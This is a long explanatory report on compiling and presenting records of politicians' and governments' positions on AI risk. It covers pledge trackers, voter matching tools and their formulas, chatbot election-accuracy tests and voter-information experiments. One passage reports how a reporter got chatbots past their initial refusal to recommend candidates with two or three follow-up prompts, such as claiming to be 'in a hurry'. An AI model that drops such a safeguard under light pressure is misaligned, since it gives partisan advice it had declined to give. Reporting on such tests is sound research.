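| A National Cyber Action Plan | December 9, 2026 | The government publishes it |
| Details of new international standards | Before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December | The UK's AI Security Institute publishes them |
| A Cabinet committee on AI, with Burnham as chair | Early 2027 | It appears in the official list of committees and meets |
| An amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Before the bill becomes law | It commits the government to review whether the new rules should cover public services |
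| The Manchester Compact | End of the UK's G20 presidency in 2027 | Other members sign a text that covers the four guardrails |

The promises with the nearest dates are the easiest to keep, because the government can fulfill them alone by publishing a document. The amendment would commit the government only to a review. The compact, which matters most for catastrophic risk, depends on other countries. At the UN in September, Burnham called for "a single set of global principles and standards", hours after Trump told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology (Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*).

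If the US refuses to sign, Burnham's supporters could say he promised only to try, since the statement refers to "the aim of agreeing" a compact. Critics could say that a compact without the country where most leading AI companies are based is a failure. A tracker should decide now how it will judge whether the promise was kept, before anyone knows which reading will suit the government. It could also score effort and result separately.

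The statement's omissions also matter. Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluations, but did not promise a law requiring them to accept, although Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding regulation. Business Quarter, in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), reports that Burnham indicated international principles should come before a British AI bill. A voter who checked only the November promises could find that all had been kept while the manifesto's promise remained unfulfilled.

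### Pledge trackers and how often governments keep their word

Pledge trackers apply this method to a government's whole program. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization, runs the best-known one. It rates presidents' campaign promises as "kept", "compromise" or "broken", and uses provisional labels such as "stalled" before the term ends. By its count, Barack Obama kept nearly half of more than 500 promises and broke about a quarter. Donald Trump, in his first term, kept about a quarter of roughly 100 and broke about half. The comparison is rough because PolitiFact's journalists chose which promises to follow, and the two lists differ greatly in length and difficulty.

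Political scientists usually count a statement as a pledge only if someone can later check whether the promised act or outcome happened. Pétry and Collette's *Measuring How Political Parties Keep Their Promises* (2009) reviewed earlier studies from North America and Europe and found that parties fulfilled 67% of their promises on average. The largest comparison, Thomson and colleagues' *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (2017), covered more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. Parties that governed alone were the most likely to keep their pledges. In coalitions, a party was more likely to keep a pledge if it held the post of prime minister or if a partner had made a similar pledge.

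These results contradict the common belief that politicians usually break their promises. They also give voters a reason to read manifestos, at least those of parties likely to govern. But 67% would be a poor estimate of the chance that the Manchester Compact succeeds. Many ordinary pledges are about a tax rate or a spending program, which a government with a majority can change by itself, and some only promise to keep things as they are. An agreement on frontier AI needs the consent of rivals, and the technology could change before the negotiators finish.

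Trackers can also give too much credit for easy pledges. A government that promises to "publish a strategy" and does so gets the same "kept" rating as one that passes a difficult law it promised. As with votes, a list of pledges is more useful than the percentage kept, especially if the hardest pledges come first.

### Monitors of positions on autonomous weapons

Researchers have for years recorded governments' positions on one AI danger, autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020) summarized the views of 97 countries. Automated Decision Research, the research arm of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, maintains an online monitor that mainly tracks whether each state supports negotiating a legally binding treaty on these weapons. It sorts states into yes, no and undecided, and supports its classifications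 with the states' official statements.

The question names a specific act, so it separates governments that a broader question would group together. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons that called for more consultations, and three voted against. Automated Decision Research counted fewer than 140 supporters of a binding treaty in 2025. Some governments are evidently more willing to discuss rules than to commit to a binding treaty.

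Governments can evade even a good question. In 2018 China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. It has also defined unacceptable weapons so narrowly that hardly any real weapon would qualify, for example as ones that nobody can switch off once they start. A "yes" from China would mislead readers who did not see the definition. Automated Decision Research belongs to a campaign for a treaty, so it has some reason to count hesitant states as supporters, but it links to the statements so that readers can check how it classified them.

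### The missing record on catastrophic risk

No comparable public record seems to exist for governments' positions on catastrophic AI risk. The OECD's large database of national AI policies is organized around policies and programs, so a country could have dozens of entries even if its government has never said whether it thinks AI could escape human control. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's list covers what parliaments do. Voters who want to compare governments on this risk have to collect the declarations, readouts and laws themselves.

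A monitor could start from the weapons monitor's design. Its main question might be whether the government supports a binding international agreement to keep advanced AI under human control. On the evidence above, the US entry at the end of November 2026 would be close to "no", with a note on Trump's unexplained guardrails. China would be "unclear", because Xi called for human control and coordination but the readout does not mention a binding agreement. The UK would also be "unclear", because Burnham wants a compact but has not said it would be binding.

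Two of the three governments would share a label, but their entries would still differ. Burnham has named an agreement and a year, so the British entry could change to "yes" or "no" as soon as a draft appears. Thorbecke reports that China has announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI. Those plans belong in a separate column for domestic rules, as does Australia's promise of mandatory safeguards for frontier companies. Without that column, a government that regulated its own companies strictly but distrusted treaties would look indifferent to the risk.

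## Showing voters the comparison: tables, matching tools and chatbots

Once the entries are ready, a compiler has to decide how to present them to voters. If someone in October 2026 wanted to show Michigan voters where Abdul El-Sayed and Mike Rogers stood on AI risk, the same evidence could leave quite different impressions depending on the format.

A table of quotations would put El-Sayed's call for a ban on superintelligence next to Rogers's statement that "we must slow down development", with dates and links. Readers could judge the words themselves without trusting someone else to classify them. But six questions with two quotations from each of two candidates make 24 quotations, which is manageable for one Senate race but not if repeated for all of Congress. Colorful remarks also attract more attention than dry ones, so fewer people would remember a candidate's sentence about incident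 reporting than a line about Frankenstein, even though the first might matter more in law.

Letter grades and colors are much quicker to read, but they look like praise or blame. Someone who thinks the danger of catastrophe is exaggerated can use the grades in Amram's AI Risk Record in reverse, but only after finding out what an A means. Words such as "supports" and "opposes" take up little more space and avoid the problem. They also help readers who cannot tell red from green.

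A prose profile, like those Stokel-Walker wrote of the possible presidential candidates, can explain mixed views such as JD Vance's, but profiles are harder to compare. If one covers data centers and the next covers China, a reader can't tell whether the second politician has said nothing about data centers or the writer left it out. Using the same subheadings in every profile, even when there is nothing to report under some of them, would solve this.

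These formats work well together. A short label can lead to the quotation it is based on, and a profile can explain cases that don't fit any label.

### A guide that records nobody's position

Another option is to give voters questions and let them collect the answers. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that criticizes how technology companies design their products, did this for the 2026 midterms. Center for Humane Technology's *Voter Guide* contains five questions to ask a candidate, with sample answers sorted into three colors:

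| Color | What the answer shows about the candidate |
|---|---|
| Green | Understands the problem, has workable solutions and puts the public interest first |
| Yellow | Is broadly aware of the problem but may not have a grasp of solutions |
| Red | Dismisses the problem and may be repeating the AI industry's arguments |

The questions cover local communities' say over AI and data centers, the lack of regulation, job losses, companies' responsibility for harmful products, and children's use of chatbots. Readers who want to know where candidates for Congress already stand have to go to a separate website.

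Because the guide does not list politicians' positions, it does not go out of date when a politician changes sides. It also works in contests where no one has compiled the candidates' positions, such as a mayoral race. The guide warns that candidates for local office may understand AI's local effects well but know less about federal regulation.

Voters, however, have to code the answers themselves. Someone who asks a question at a town hall must remember the answer and pick a color on the spot, without a second opinion. Most people never get the chance to question a Senate candidate, and those who do have no obvious way to share the answer with other voters.

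The colors also combine what a candidate knows, what the candidate proposes, and whose interests the candidate serves. A candidate might study AI closely and conclude that existing liability law is enough. That answer shows understanding, so it isn't yellow, and it doesn't dismiss the problem, so it isn't clearly red. Voters who favor the new rules that the Center for Humane Technology wants can probably use the colors as they are, while those who want few rules could still ask the questions but would have to sort the answers differently.

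Catastrophic risk is not one of the five topics. A candidate might bring it up when asked about regulation, but could also score green on all five without having thought about it. Someone who cares about this risk could add a question such as "Should the government be able to stop the release of a frontier model that fails a safety test?" and sort the answers by policy: yes, no, or only after the model has caused harm. People on both sides of the argument could use those categories.

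The center also publishes a guide for campaigns, which covers five AI challenges and advises on how to discuss them in ways that connect with people. Candidates who have read it will have a good idea of what counts as a green answer, so the questions are a weaker test of their understanding. Still, a candidate who gives the recommended answer in public has made a commitment of sorts. A follow-up question about which bill the candidate would vote for is harder to prepare for.

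### How a matching tool ranks candidates

Voting advice applications automate the comparison. They are common in European countries with many parties, and most follow similar steps:

1. The makers choose a few dozen policy statements on which the parties disagree.
2. They find out each party's position. StemWijzer in the Netherlands and Wahl-O-Mat in Germany ask the parties. At Kieskompas, another Dutch tool, researchers work from the parties' published statements and invite the parties to respond.
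3. The user agrees or disagrees with each statement and can usually mark some as especially important.
4. The program calculates how well the user's answers match each party's.
5. It ranks the parties and shows the statements on which each one agrees with the user.

According to Security Management, a Dutch trade publication, the Dutch tools show where the parties stand and which ones best fit the user's preferences, without giving voting advice. That is a fair description of the calculation, but a user who sees one party at the top of a list may well take it as advice.

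To calculate a match, the program turns each answer into a number, for example 1 for "agree", 0.5 for "neutral" and 0 for "disagree". A common formula is

match = 1 − Σ *wᵢ* |*uᵢ* − *cᵢ*| / Σ *wᵢ*

where *uᵢ* is the user's answer to statement *i*, *cᵢ* is the candidate's answer, and *wᵢ* is the weight the user gives the statement. The fraction is the weighted average distance between the two sets of answers. A match of 1, or 100%, means that they are identical, and 0 means that they are opposite on everything.

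Here is how the calculation might work for AI policy, with equal weights:

| Statement | User | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers should have frontier models independently tested before release | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Developers should report serious incidents to the government | 1 | no answer | 1 |
| Federal law should override state AI laws | 0 | no answer | 0.5 |
| The government should be able to pause a dangerous model | 1 | no answer | 0.5 |

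Candidate B's distances from the user are 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5. They average 0.25, so B's match is 75%. Candidate A's match depends entirely on what the program does with the three blanks:

| Treatment of blanks | Candidate A | Candidate B | Who ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 100% | 75% | A |
| Count them as 0.5 | 62.5% | 75% | B |
| Count them as complete disagreement | 25% | 75% | B |

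Dropping the blanks rewards a candidate for answering only the popular question. Counting them as 0.5 assigns A a moderate position that A never took, a problem Gara warned about in the scoring of political parties. It can also reward silence. For a user who answers 0.5 to all four statements, A would score 87.5% and B 75%, because the program treats A's blanks as perfect agreement. Counting blanks as complete disagreement discourages silence but may misrepresent the candidate, who can leave a question blank for reasons unrelated to policy.

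A's true match lies between 25%, if A disagrees with the user on the other three statements, and 100%, if A agrees on all of them. A tool could display "agrees with you on the one statement answered; three unanswered" and rank only candidates who have answered, say, at least three-quarters of the statements. Its makers could also fill gaps using a candidate's speeches or votes, as long as they mark which answers came from the candidate and which from a coder.

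Missing entries matter more for AI than for taxes or abortion because so many candidates have no recorded position on AI. It is easier to collect positions for tools that cover parties, since a party has the staff to fill in a questionnaire.

### How much the statements and the formula matter

The formula can change the ranking even when everyone answers every statement. Suppose a third candidate, C, answers 1, 1, 0, 0. C agrees with the user on the first three statements and disagrees completely about pausing dangerous models, while B is halfway between agreement and disagreement on two statements.

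*Recommender Systems for Democracy* (2025) lists several ways to measure the distance between a voter and a candidate. The formula above uses the "city-block" distance, which adds up the differences. An agreement count gives credit only for identical answers. Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance of school geometry, squares each difference before adding, so one large disagreement counts for more than two small ones. Scaled from 0 to 100%, they give:

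| Method | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|
| City-block distance | 75% | 75% |
| Agreement count | 50% | 75% |
| Euclidean distance | 65% | 50% |

The first method produces a tie, the second favors C and the third favors B. None is wrong, and the right one depends on whether the user prefers a candidate who is lukewarm on two issues or one who is firmly opposed on one. B is clearly better than C for someone who sees the power to pause a model as the only protection against catastrophe. That user could also give the fourth statement extra weight, which would break the tie under the first method.

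The method a matching tool uses to calculate its results can change the advice voters get in practice. *The Design Effects of Voting Advice Applications* (Louwerse and Rosema, 2014) applied other methods to the answers real users had given to StemWijzer and found that most of them would have received different advice.

The choice of statements also affects a matching tool's results. Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans, in *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection* (2009), simulated hundreds of thousands of alternative questionnaires using Belgian voters' answers to a larger pool of statements, and found that different selections favored different parties. This can happen even when no individual statement is slanted. If a tool includes three statements on data centers and one on testing frontier models, data centers get three times the weight of model testing unless the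 user changes the weighting.

Matching tools may give AI risk little space. Wahl-O-Mat, run by Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, had 38 statements in its version for the February 2025 federal election. One was about letting the police use automatic facial recognition at railway stations, which concerns a use of AI and civil liberties. None was about frontier models or catastrophic risk. Tools in other countries may have included more on AI risk.

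There are reasonable grounds for leaving AI risk out of a matching tool. A statement does not help users choose between parties if most parties have no position on it or all of them agree. This reason will weaken as the parties begin to disagree about binding rules for frontier AI.

Even if a tool included a statement on catastrophic risk, the statement would have only a small effect on a party's match. With 38 equally weighted statements, complete disagreement on one lowers the match by 1/38, or 2.6 percentage points. Doubling that statement's weight raises this to 2/39, or 5.1 points. A voter who cares mainly about AI would do better to look up the parties' answers to that statement than to rely on the overall ranking. A tool devoted only to AI policy would give such voters a more useful ranking, but it could not show them what they would be giving up on other issues.

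### Voters who ask a chatbot instead

Increasingly, a voter may use a position record without seeing it. The voter asks a chatbot about a candidate, and the chatbot finds a record online and summarizes it in a sentence or two. The summary can leave out the rubric, the date and any note that an entry is uncertain.

In September 2026 Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through the ballot with ChatGPT. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) quotes part of the conversation. On immigration, ChatGPT summarized the record of the Republican senator Shelley Moore Capito, then wrote that the other candidate, Rachel Fetty Anderson, had published less detail and that it had "avoided assigning her generic Democratic positions without evidence". This is the correct way to treat a missing answer, whereas some matching programs would assign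 a midpoint score. But this is only one conversation, and a chatbot's description of its own method is weak evidence of what it did.

Other voters told NPR that they use chatbots for minor races with little news coverage and to make tables comparing candidates for governor. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, warned that a chatbot might select facts that support the way a voter is already leaning, making the voter more confident without teaching them much.

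How many people do this is hard to say, because surveys ask different questions:

- Two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information, in a National Conference on Citizenship survey that Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, cite.
- Only 9% of voters said they had ever used AI tools to learn about politics or make a decision as a voter, according to a 2026 poll in the newsletter Anchor Change.
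- In a June 2026 poll, 21% of voters under 35 said they would actively seek information from chatbots, compared with 8% of those over 65, according to Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*.

Someone who asked where to vote would count under the first question but might not under the second. People may also use AI without reporting it. Anchor Change points to another poll, in which 62% of voters planned to use Google Search to learn about candidates. Google often puts an AI-written summary above its search results, so many of those voters will have read one without thinking of it as AI.

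Two accounts of the same survey result differ on how many American adults use chatbots to search for information. The Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that about half of adults use chatbots, up from a third in 2024. NPR reports that about 42% of those users search for information with them, which would be roughly one adult in five. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* puts the share at about four in ten of all adults, twice as many people.

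A survey of 2,499 British adults around the 2024 general election found that 32% of chatbot users had asked chatbots about politics, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, according to the UK AI Security Institute. Voting Monitor's *What AI tools tell voters about the races that decide the Senate* cites a figure that about one in seven American voters used AI for election information that year.

### How accurate the answers were in 2026

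Several groups tested chatbots before the midterms. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) describes a test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organization that studies extremism and disinformation. ISD asked six companies' default models 15 ordinary voter questions per state, along with five questions built on disputed claims. Greenwood (2026) summarizes the results from 2,400 prompts and responses in English and Spanish in *Voters Are Asking AI About Elections. The Results Are Mixed*.

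For the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, the consulting firm Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots on voting logistics. McQue (2026) covered the study for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) gives the study's figures. Schaul and Duncan of The Washington Post had six chatbots make more than 3,000 voter guides for addresses in every US county. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions on news topics, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

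| Test | What counted as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ISD | An incomplete, inaccurate or outdated answer to an ordinary question | 29% in English, 55% in Spanish |
| Dewey Square Group | An inaccurate or outdated answer on voting logistics | 13.9%, including 5.9% that could mislead a voter |
| The Washington Post | No congressional district, or the wrong one | 48% named none; 22% of the rest were wrong |
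| Forum AI | At least one factual error in an answer about elections | Nearly 36% |

These figures conflict less than they seem to. More than half of the English answers that ISD counted as failures were incomplete or unclear. Only about 12% of all English answers were outdated or inaccurate, close to Dewey Square Group's 13.9%. The Post's test was harder because chatbots had to match a street address to a district. About 41% of the guides gave the right district, 11% gave a wrong one and 48% gave none. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity gave the fewest wrong districts only because they usually gave none.

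Accuracy varied greatly between chatbots. In ISD's test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the English questions, compared with 64% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and 61% for Meta's Muse Spark. Dewey Square Group found that ChatGPT's answers to voting questions were wrong or out of date one time in ten, and Claude's one time in three. Anthropic replied that part of the research had used Claude through a programming interface, where some safeguards may not have been active. According to Bot Mutiny, the nonprofit answered that it had compared Claude with and without that interface and found similar results.

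The chatbots were much better at rejecting false premises. Greenwood reports that when asked, for instance, how many noncitizens vote in Ohio without getting caught, they refuted the premise in 91% of English responses and 89% of Spanish ones.

All these tests mainly covered voting procedures, districts or general news, and none measured how well chatbots report politicians' positions on AI risk. There is little reason to expect better results on those positions, because they may have changed recently and, unlike election dates, they have no official source or single right answer.

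### Asking a chatbot whom to vote for

Chatbots usually decline at first to recommend a candidate, but users can easily get around the refusal. McQue posed as three New York voters: a liberal concerned about abortion rights, a conservative opposed to gun regulations, and an independent worried about the cost of living. All five chatbots refused the first request. After two or three prompts in all, including one saying that the user was "in a hurry", every chatbot except Google's Gemini gave the liberal and the conservative a list of candidates, but none gave a list to the independent.

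OpenAI objected that the experiment was designed to produce a particular response and did not reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that Claude's lists only applied the criteria in the prompts, and that about one in 10,000 American conversations with Claude in one week of September included a request for voting advice. The share of voters who ever ask for such advice is bound to be higher, since someone may have hundreds of conversations with a chatbot in a year and needs to ask in only one of them to be counted.

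The independent's experience is probably closest to what a voter worried about AI risk would get. Positions on abortion and guns largely follow party lines, so a chatbot can produce a list from party labels alone. Party labels would not be enough for frontier AI, where a chatbot needs evidence about each candidate. Without it, refusing may be the best response.

Before the Dutch election of October 29, 2025, the Dutch data protection authority ran a test with a clearer standard of correctness, comparing four chatbots with StemWijzer and Kieskompas. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56% of cases, and in more than 80% for one chatbot. University of Amsterdam (2025) notes that several smaller parties hardly ever came first, even when the voter's positions matched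 theirs perfectly.

This is strong evidence of error, because a voter who agrees with a party on everything has an obvious best match. The two favored parties had come first and second in the previous election, so they may have been the ones that appeared most often in the models' training data. The authority called the bias clear but not deliberate, according to International IDEA. D66, a centrist party that rarely appeared in the chatbots' advice, later won the most votes.

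University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that Danish researchers reached a similar conclusion about ChatGPT, Gemini and other chatbots. A matching tool, which uses simple arithmetic, is therefore safer than a chatbot for small parties and for a small issue such as catastrophic risk. Anyone can repeat the calculation and find the statement that produced a surprising result.

### What Voting Monitor measured

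During the American campaign, Voting Monitor put the same voter questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok every day, and by the beginning of November it had collected 274,931 answers. A typical question described an undecided voter, named the issue that voter cared about most, and asked which candidate's record fit best. The program listed the candidates in random order so that a chatbot's preference for the first option would not always help the same candidate.

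Given identical questions, at least one of the four chatbots named a different candidate from the others 42% of the time. A voter's choice of chatbot could therefore change the answer. Some of the disagreement may be chance, though, since the same chatbot can answer the same question differently on different days. Asking each chatbot several times a day would separate this chance variation from differences between the chatbots.

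Voting Monitor also compared the chatbots' choices with the polls:

| Race | Polls | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan Senate | El-Sayed +1.8 | El-Sayed +4.6 |
| Ohio Senate | Brown +4.6 | Brown +23 |
| Iowa Senate | Hinson +1.0 | Hinson +11 |
| Maine Senate | Jackson +0.7 | Collins +12 |
| Alaska Senate | Peltola +1.2 | Sullivan +12 |

Brown, El-Sayed, Jackson and Peltola are Democrats, and the others are Republicans. The chatbots did not consistently favor either party, but in seven of the eight races with polls, their choices were more lopsided than the voters' by over two points.

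The polls are a poor standard for judging whether the gaps show bias. Pollsters ask people whom they will vote for, whereas Voting Monitor asked which candidate fit a stated priority. A question about protecting Alaska's environment has a different right answer from one about expanding oil drilling, so the totals depend on which priorities the site included. A better standard would be a coded record of the candidates' positions, against which each answer could be marked right or wrong.

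The site's own summaries also need checking. On November 1 it published a finding, written by Claude Sonnet 5 and checked by GPT-5.5, that the Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins was well ahead in the polls for governor of Alaska. A comparison on the same page showed the Republican Bernadette Wilson leading the polls by 2.4 points. Different polls or dates might explain the contradiction, but a chatbot that read the page could repeat either claim.

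MIT researchers studying chatbots' election answers think it is too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias, Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*. One of the researchers, Adam Berinsky, said voters should still be wary of treating AI as a neutral source.

### Writing a record that chatbots can cite correctly

Chatbots often make mistakes because their sources contain errors. When the Post asked for a voter guide for an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT placed the address in the wrong congressional district. It had copied the mistake from a small website that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site's owner, Kevin Cronin, told Schaul and Duncan that he was surprised to be cited, called himself "just a guy with a laptop", and fixed the error.

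A chatbot may pick up a small site that few people visit, which is encouraging for volunteers who keep a position record. But one wrong entry can also reach voters who will never see the correction. OpenAI and Anthropic have arranged for the nonprofit Democracy Works to supply official voting information, but no official body publishes politicians' positions on AI risk, so chatbots have to take those from news articles, campaign pages and records. Some campaigns now write material in the hope that chatbots will repeat it.

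A record's makers can reduce mistakes by writing each entry so that it still makes sense when a chatbot copies it without the rest of the page:

| Easy to misread | Easier to cite correctly |
|---|---|
| "Khanna: supports pause" | "In August 2026 Representative Ro Khanna of California supported a pause on data center construction in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin." |
| An orange question mark beside "Labor" | "By April 30, 2025, the Australian Labor Party had not said clearly whether it supported an AI Safety Institute. Its industry minister had promised one in May 2024." |
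| An empty cell | "We searched the candidate's website and interviews on October 1, 2026 and found no statement on frontier AI." |
| "Grade: B" | "Grade B for concern about catastrophic risk. The grade does not measure support for any law." |

The longer entries name the person, the date and the policy in ordinary text. A program that reads only text may miss a color or symbol, and it may not connect a grade with a legend at the bottom of the page. The third entry also makes a chatbot less likely to fill the gap with the party's usual position.

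Each politician should have a separate page with a permanent address, so that a chatbot does not confuse two people in the same long table. The page should show the current entry first and label older ones clearly. Interactive charts also need a text version, because some programs that read web pages cannot run JavaScript. Voting Monitor's charts require JavaScript, but the site also publishes its data as plain text and in JSON, a format that other programs can read easily.

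Some projects avoid the open web. VoteMate, a nonprofit, built an assistant that answers questions about a voter's own ballot using data from Democracy Works, Ballotpedia, Congress.gov and other selected sources. Stanford researchers plan to compare it with leading general-purpose models on accuracy and neutrality, according to the university's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*. Restricting the sources keeps out unreliable websites, but the assistant can't answer questions about AI risk unless one of its sources covers the subject.

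A compiler can test how accurately chatbots report a record by asking four of them for the positions of 20 politicians, five times each, and comparing the 400 answers with the entries. The most useful checks are whether the chatbot names the right person, gives the date, separates positions on data centers from positions on frontier AI, and says when the record is blank. If one kind of mistake keeps coming up, the compiler can rewrite the entries and repeat the test a few weeks later to see whether the new wording helped.

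## What the information changes among voters and politicians

For a position record to change a vote, a voter has to see it, understand it, care about the issue, find a difference between the candidates, and switch candidates because of that difference. Even if 90% of the voters who reached each step completed it, only 59% would complete all five. At 80% per step, 33% would, and at 50%, 3% would.

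In practice the losses are probably much larger. This example uses invented shares for a Senate race with a million voters:

| Step | Share who get through | Voters left |
|---|---|---|
| See the record | 10% | 100,000 |
| Understand it | 70% | 70,000 |
| Care about the issue | 20% | 14,000 |
| Find a difference between the candidates | 50% | 7,000 |
| Choose a different candidate | 10% | 700 |

If 525 of these 700 voters moved to one candidate and 175 to the other, the gap between the candidates would change by 700 votes, or 0.07 percentage points. That would matter only in a very close race.

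The steps are not independent, because people who already worry about AI are the most likely to look for a record on it. If 60% rather than 20% of those who saw and understood the record cared about the issue, the record would change 2,100 votes. But these people may already know where the candidates stand.

A compiler can't prevent some of the losses. In Michigan's Senate race, for example, even a perfect record in mid-September 2026 would have shown little difference between El-Sayed and Rogers on slowing AI.

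### Telling voters about incumbents

A set of coordinated field experiments found that giving voters information about incumbents had almost no effect on how they voted. Dunning, Grossman and colleagues (2019), in *Voter information campaigns and political accountability*, planned seven trials and completed six, in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda. Within the two months before an election, they used flyers, text messages or videos to give randomly chosen voters factual, nonpartisan information on matters such as legislators' activity, irregular spending and the quality of public services.

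Whether a fact helps an incumbent depends on what the voter believed before. In Benin, the researchers first asked voters whether their representative took part in the National Assembly's sessions more or less than others did. They counted information as good news if it exceeded the voter's expectations and as bad news if it fell short. The estimated effect of good news was a gain of 0.6 percentage points in the incumbent's vote share (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 3.2). The estimate for bad news was also a gain, of 0.4 points (−2.8 to 3.5), although bad news was expected to reduce the incumbent's share.

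The pooled data contained 24,007 observations, enough to reliably detect a change of about 5 votes in every 100. A smaller effect could have gone unnoticed, even one large enough to decide a close election. Still, the result did not depend on one way of analyzing the data. Dunning and colleagues ran thousands of alternative analyses, and fewer than 1% of those on vote choice found a significant effect.

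Voters' earlier beliefs barely correlated with the facts, so they had a lot to learn. Some had trouble understanding the information, but the more important problem seems to have been that, on average, it did not change what voters thought of politicians' honesty or effort.

One of the two Ugandan trials most resembled a position record, because it covered candidates' policy positions and professional experience. Its effect on support for incumbents was too small to distinguish from zero in the pooled analysis, though a separate analysis found that it moved some voters toward opposition candidates. In Benin, the information worked better when researchers also explained why legislators' activity mattered. Someone publishing a record on AI risk might similarly explain what a safety test is for before listing which politicians support one.

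Three of the teams also tried presenting the information in public, so that voters knew their neighbors had heard it too. Good news had a large effect when presented this way, but most of that effect came from a single trial. A record that local newspapers and community groups discuss may therefore have more effect than one that people read alone, though the evidence is weak.

### What matching tools do to votes

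Studies of voting advice applications at first seem far more encouraging. Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz, in *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Voting Advice Applications*, combined 55 estimates from 22 studies, with 73,673 participants in nine countries. Using such a tool went with 1.87 times the odds of voting and 1.44 times the odds of changing one's choice of party. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.)

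Most of these studies compared people who chose to use a tool with people who did not. Users tend to be more interested in politics, so many of them would have voted anyway. In the experiments, where researchers randomly decided whom to invite, the odds ratios fell to 1.24 for voting and 1.04 for changing one's choice, and neither differed significantly from 1, which means no effect. The table shows what the ratios would mean if 70% of people voted without the tool and 20% changed their choice:

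| Outcome | Without the tool (assumed) | With it, all studies | With it, experiments only | 95% range for the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 70% | 81% | 74% | 68% to 80% |
| Changes choice of party | 20% | 26% | 21% | 18% to 24% |

The older experiments may have missed real effects. In *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?*, Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues point out that many participants ignored their instructions. In one German experiment, 65% of the people encouraged to use a tool did so, but so did 29% of the others, so usage differed by only 36 percentage points between the groups. If using the tool raised some outcome by 10 points, a simple comparison of the groups would show a rise of only 3.6 points.

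Counting how many people switch parties also misses part of the effect. A tool may persuade one user to leave a party and another, who was about to leave, to stay. Both followed the advice, but the number of switchers is the same as it would have been without the tool.

Germann and colleagues avoided these problems in an experiment with more than 3,000 British voters around the 2024 general election. They sent one group directly from the survey to a matching tool and back, and recorded the advice each person received. The others answered the same policy questions without seeing any advice, so the researchers knew what advice this group would have received.

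People who saw the advice became better at judging how close they were to each party, and their party preferences moved toward the advice. These effects weakened over time but lasted beyond the election. The tool also influenced the final choices of undecided voters, but it did not raise turnout. When the researchers analyzed the same data the older way, by counting switchers, they found no effect. This makes their explanation for the earlier null results more convincing, although theirs is only one experiment and several earlier ones found no effect.

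*Do Voting Advice Applications Change Political Behavior?* (2021) compares Swiss cantons with and without the matching tool smartvote, which was introduced at different times in different cantons. It reports no effect on turnout, but more voters split their ballots to pick individual candidates instead of accepting a party's list. This is encouraging for records on AI risk, because members of the same party often disagree about it.

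### Voter guides where the party label doesn't help

In San Francisco's 2018 special election for mayor, five of the eight official candidates were Democrats, so voters could learn little from party labels about how they differed. For *The Civic Option?* (2022), Boudreau, Elmendorf and MacKenzie surveyed registered voters a week before election day. They asked about ten local policies, such as cash grants for homeless people, that the candidates had addressed in public questionnaires. They then presented four of the candidates in pairs and asked whom each person preferred. The analysis included 766 people.

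| What people received | Share choosing the candidate closer to their own views |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8% |
| The parties' endorsements | 60.0% |
| A voter guide with the candidates' positions on seven issues | 61.4% |

People without information did only slightly better than chance. The guide improved the result by 7.6 percentage points, about as much as the endorsements did. It was a plain table, similar to many position records, with question marks where a candidate had not answered.

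The researchers let another group choose between the guide, the endorsements and nothing. Just over half (50.8%) wanted information, and three-quarters of those picked the guide. People with little interest in politics were more likely than others to ask for something. To estimate the effect on those who accepted the offer, Boudreau and colleagues divided the whole group's improvement by the share who accepted:

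effect on those who accepted = improvement in the whole group / share who accepted

People who accepted the offer improved by about 9 percentage points, which implies an average improvement of about 4.6 points among everyone who received it. The calculation assumes that the offer had no effect on people who turned it down.

This is the most hopeful result for someone compiling a guide, but the survey removed the hardest step, which is getting voters to look up the information. The information was one click away, and participants received a $5 gift card. The researchers emailed 66,645 voters and received 977 completed surveys, so participants may have been unusually willing to read about local politics. The survey also recorded preferences between pairs of candidates, not actual votes.

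A chatbot might make information easier to find. In 2024, Stanford University researchers tested an AI voter guide, based on Ballotpedia's data, on 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Those who used it rated it as accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. Such trust helps voters believe the information, but they can trust a guide and still vote as planned.

### Correcting a mistaken belief

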